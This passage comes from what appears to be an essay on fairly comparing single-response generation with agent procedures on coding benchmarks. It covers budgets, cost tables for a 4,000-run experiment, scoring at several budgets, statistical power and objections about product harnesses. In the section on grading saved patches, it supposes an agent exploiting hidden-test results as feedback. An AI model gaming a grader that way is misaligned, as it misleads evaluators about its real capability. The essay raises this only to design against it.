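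The budget should limit tokens and time separately. A single pool of credits is convenient, but it needs an exchange rate between tokens and minutes, and a different rate might reverse the ranking. Epoch AI limits runs in its SWE-bench Verified evaluation to two million uncached tokens, so a long history that the provider has cached hardly counts against an agent. This limit is closer to the real cost than a limit on all tokens, but it ignores the cost of cache reads.

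Each price needs a date because prices change quickly. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. They also found that Claude Opus 4.1 was among the most efficient models on three of eight benchmarks when they counted tokens, but on only one when they counted dollars.

Three runs per task are becoming common. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) describes a change to three trials per model, with both pass@3 and pass^3, and curves of performance at different effort levels. Effort curves show how performance changes when a model reasons for longer. A comparison of procedures still needs budget curves, because the same extra money could also buy more responses or more agent steps.

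### An experiment with 4,000 runs

Suppose a benchmark has 200 audited tasks, and one model attempts each of them five times with each of four procedures. That makes

200 × 4 × 5 = 4,000 runs,

or 1,000 per procedure. For repeated responses, one run means drawing several responses and submitting one. The design covers one context level, and each further level would add another 4,000 runs.

Vals AI's archived SWE-bench leaderboard provides prices for the agent. mini-SWE-agent cost an average of $1.29 per task with Claude Opus 5, $0.76 with Kimi K3 and $0.04 with GPT-5.6 Luna. For a single response, assume a prompt with 25,400 tokens of code, the average in Sam-Bodden's experiment with complete files, and an output of 6,000 tokens. At the token prices that Hamdi and colleagues list, a response costs about $0.28 with Opus 5:

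25,400 × $5/1,000,000 + 6,000 × $25/1,000,000 = $0.127 + $0.150.

To match the budgets, repeated responses and the pipeline may each spend as much per run as the average agent run.

| Procedure, 1,000 runs each | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | $277 | $166 | $14 |
| Repeated responses with selection | $1,290 | $760 | $40 |
| Fixed pipeline | $1,290 | $760 | $40 |
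| Minimal agent | $1,290 | $760 | $40 |
| Total | $4,147 | $2,446 | $134 |

$1.29 buys four full-price responses from Opus 5, or about seven if the provider caches the shared prompt at the usual rates. Seven attempts with a fair selection step are a much stronger baseline for the agent than one attempt.

These totals are probably low for a new benchmark, because SWE-bench Verified has become easy for strong models and tasks that leave room for improvement usually take longer. In Orlanski and colleagues' data, the most expensive model cost an average of $3.17 per stage. At that price, the three larger procedures would together cost about $9,500. At HAL's average of $1.84 per run, all 4,000 runs would cost about $7,400. Most research groups could not afford much longer tasks, such as the 34 described in Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*, which have a budget of 20 hours each.

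The table also leaves out the cost of the machines that run the tests and the engineers who audit flagged tasks. An agent run with Opus 5 took 9 minutes and 37 seconds on average, so 1,000 runs would take about 160 hours on one machine, or a little over three hours on 50. The audit would probably be the largest expense. If engineers spent two hours on each flagged task, as they did for SWE-Bench Pro V2, the audit would cost more than the calls to any of these models.

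#### Scores at several budgets from the same runs

The 1,000 agent runs can produce a score at every budget up to the limit. After each action that changes a file, the harness saves the patch and the amount spent so far. Once the run is over, the grader tests each saved patch on a clean copy of the repository. An agent working on the `kernS` bug might leave this record:

| Spent so far | State of the repository | Hidden tests |
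|---|---|---|
| $0.15 | No change yet | Fail |
| $0.30 | `kern` set to an empty string | Fail |
| $0.60 | Faulty line moved to the right place | Pass |
| $0.90 | Extra cleanup has broken another function | Fail |
| $1.20 | Cleanup undone and patch submitted | Pass |

The score at a given budget depends on the latest state the agent had reached within that budget. This run therefore fails at $0.50, passes at $0.75, fails at $1.00 and passes at $1.25. Repeating the lookup for all 1,000 runs gives a success curve without any new model calls. Counting the run as solved at every budget from $0.60 onwards because one state had passed would be wrong, since that would use the hidden tests to choose the answer, as pass@k does.

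*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) provides a precedent by running the benchmark's grader outside the agent's workspace after every action, on selected SymPy tasks. The agent must not see these results, because it could then use the hidden tests as feedback.

Saved responses are even easier to reuse. Seven responses to the same task contain 35 different groups of three, so an experimenter can estimate the score for three responses by applying the selection step to every group and averaging the results. The first response in each repeated run is also a complete single-response run, so a team short of money could drop the 1,000 separate single responses and still have that baseline.

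The curve probably understates what the agent could do with a small budget, because an agent that is given the limit in advance may start editing sooner. Rerunning the agent on the 200 tasks with a stated limit of $0.50 would test this and cost at most $100. If the new score is close to the curve at $0.50, the saved states are a good substitute for such runs.

The benchmark would also need to plot the curve against time, since a procedure that performs best for a given number of dollars may do worse than others when a developer can wait only two minutes.

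#### What 200 tasks and five runs can detect

To compare two procedures, an experimenter averages the five results for each procedure on each task and subtracts one average from the other. The mean of the 200 differences is the measured gap, and a 95% interval is roughly

mean difference ± 1.96 × s/√200,

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. If s is 40 percentage points, the interval is ±5.5 points.

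If two procedures were equally good on every task and a rerun changed 13% of the outcomes, five runs would reduce the detectable difference from 7.1 points to 3.2. Five runs could therefore detect the gaps of ten points or more in some of the experiments above, but not a gain of one or two points. If the procedures succeed on different tasks, the intervals must also be wider for the result to apply beyond these 200 tasks. More reruns would not remove this added uncertainty, so after five runs extra money is better spent on adding tasks.

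### Objections to putting both on one benchmark

A full repository task often cannot fairly be given in a single prompt, because selecting the relevant code is a large part of the work. If the benchmark selected the code for the single-pass system, poor choices would make the results mostly a measure of the benchmark's search program, while supplying exactly the right files would do some of the system's work for it.

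Testing at several context levels makes this problem measurable, though it doesn't remove it. If a single response does badly with the repository alone but well with the correct files, the gap is due to the lack of search. Neither score has to be treated as the real one. Since the correct files alone may not be enough, the auditors should also check that each prompt contains the information needed for a solution.

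Some coding tasks supply all the necessary information at the start. Every SlopCodeBench problem begins with an empty directory, so the specification is the complete input for the first stage. A single response could attempt all 36 first stages unchanged, and later stages too as long as the accumulated code fits in the prompt. Command-line tasks such as repairing a live database belong in an agent benchmark, because the necessary information appears only when somebody acts on the system. Results from a shared benchmark do not apply to those tasks.

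Another objection is that buyers care only about whole products. Someone choosing between two subscriptions has little use for the score of a minimal harness they will never run, and the same model can perform quite differently in a product. HAL's team tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. It scored 77.8%, or 95.5% after manual grading, and the team declared the benchmark solved. They report that it did far better than in their earlier harness. But Claude Opus 4.1 scored only 42.2% in Claude Code, against 51.1% in the earlier harness, so the results for one pairing of model and harness would have misled a buyer of the other.

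Products should therefore be able to enter a shared benchmark as they are, under the same grader, network rules and cost records. HAL's interface already makes this fairly simple, since the Python function can contain a whole product or a single model call. The baselines then show buyers what the more elaborate system adds for its price. Vals AI's archived board gives an idea of the result:

| Model | Harness | SWE-bench Verified: solved | Cost per task |
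|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | mini-SWE-agent | 88.6% | $1.92 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 85.8% | $0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 82.6% | $1.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 76.4% | $0.65 |
| GPT-5.5 | Factory | 76.2% | $1.13 |

In these results, the products solved somewhat fewer tasks than the bare command line, but for less money. The gap for Opus 4.8 could be chance, but the six-point gap for GPT-5.5 is less likely to be. The entries may also differ in date and reasoning settings, so the table does not isolate the effect of the harness. It still shows a buyer that Factory cost more than Codex for nearly the same score, and that mini-SWE-agent is worth trying if failures are expensive. Neither product has a single-response entry for comparison, so the buyer cannot tell how many of these tasks needed an agent.

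The third objection is that developers now train many models to work in agent loops, so taking the loop away may test them under conditions they were not trained for. If a model has learned to look up a function instead of recalling it, a prompt that forbids lookups will make single-pass generation seem weaker than it would be with a model trained to answer directly. Orlanski and colleagues make a related argument for using each company's own harness, because leading models are trained for it and most developers use it.

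The handicap is real, but the available results suggest it is not severe. On the extended FEM-Bench, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each succeeded in 82.4% of their single-response runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 did slightly better. Those tasks supplied everything the model needed, though, so a model trained to explore could lose more in a large repository. In the Vals AI figures, both models solved at least as many tasks in mini-SWE-agent as in their makers' products, which is some evidence against a large penalty for running a model outside its maker's harness.

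How much the handicap matters depends on what the score is for. A user of Claude Opus 5 can't change how Anthropic trained it and wants to know whether it works better in a loop, so the effect of training belongs in the result. A researcher who wants to know whether feedback helps language models in general has to separate the effect of feedback from the effect of training, which requires more than one model. The cleanest test would train two copies of the same base model, one to answer directly and one to use tools, and run both with all four procedures. Few groups outside the large companies could afford this. A cheaper option is to test several models with different training and see whether the agent's advantage is larger for those trained mainly as agents.

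Each procedure should also have its own prompt, answer format and reasoning allowance. An experimenter can tune these on a separate set of practice tasks, giving each procedure the same number of trials. Giving an agent's prompt to a model without tools would put the model at an avoidable disadvantage, in addition to the one that comes from its training.
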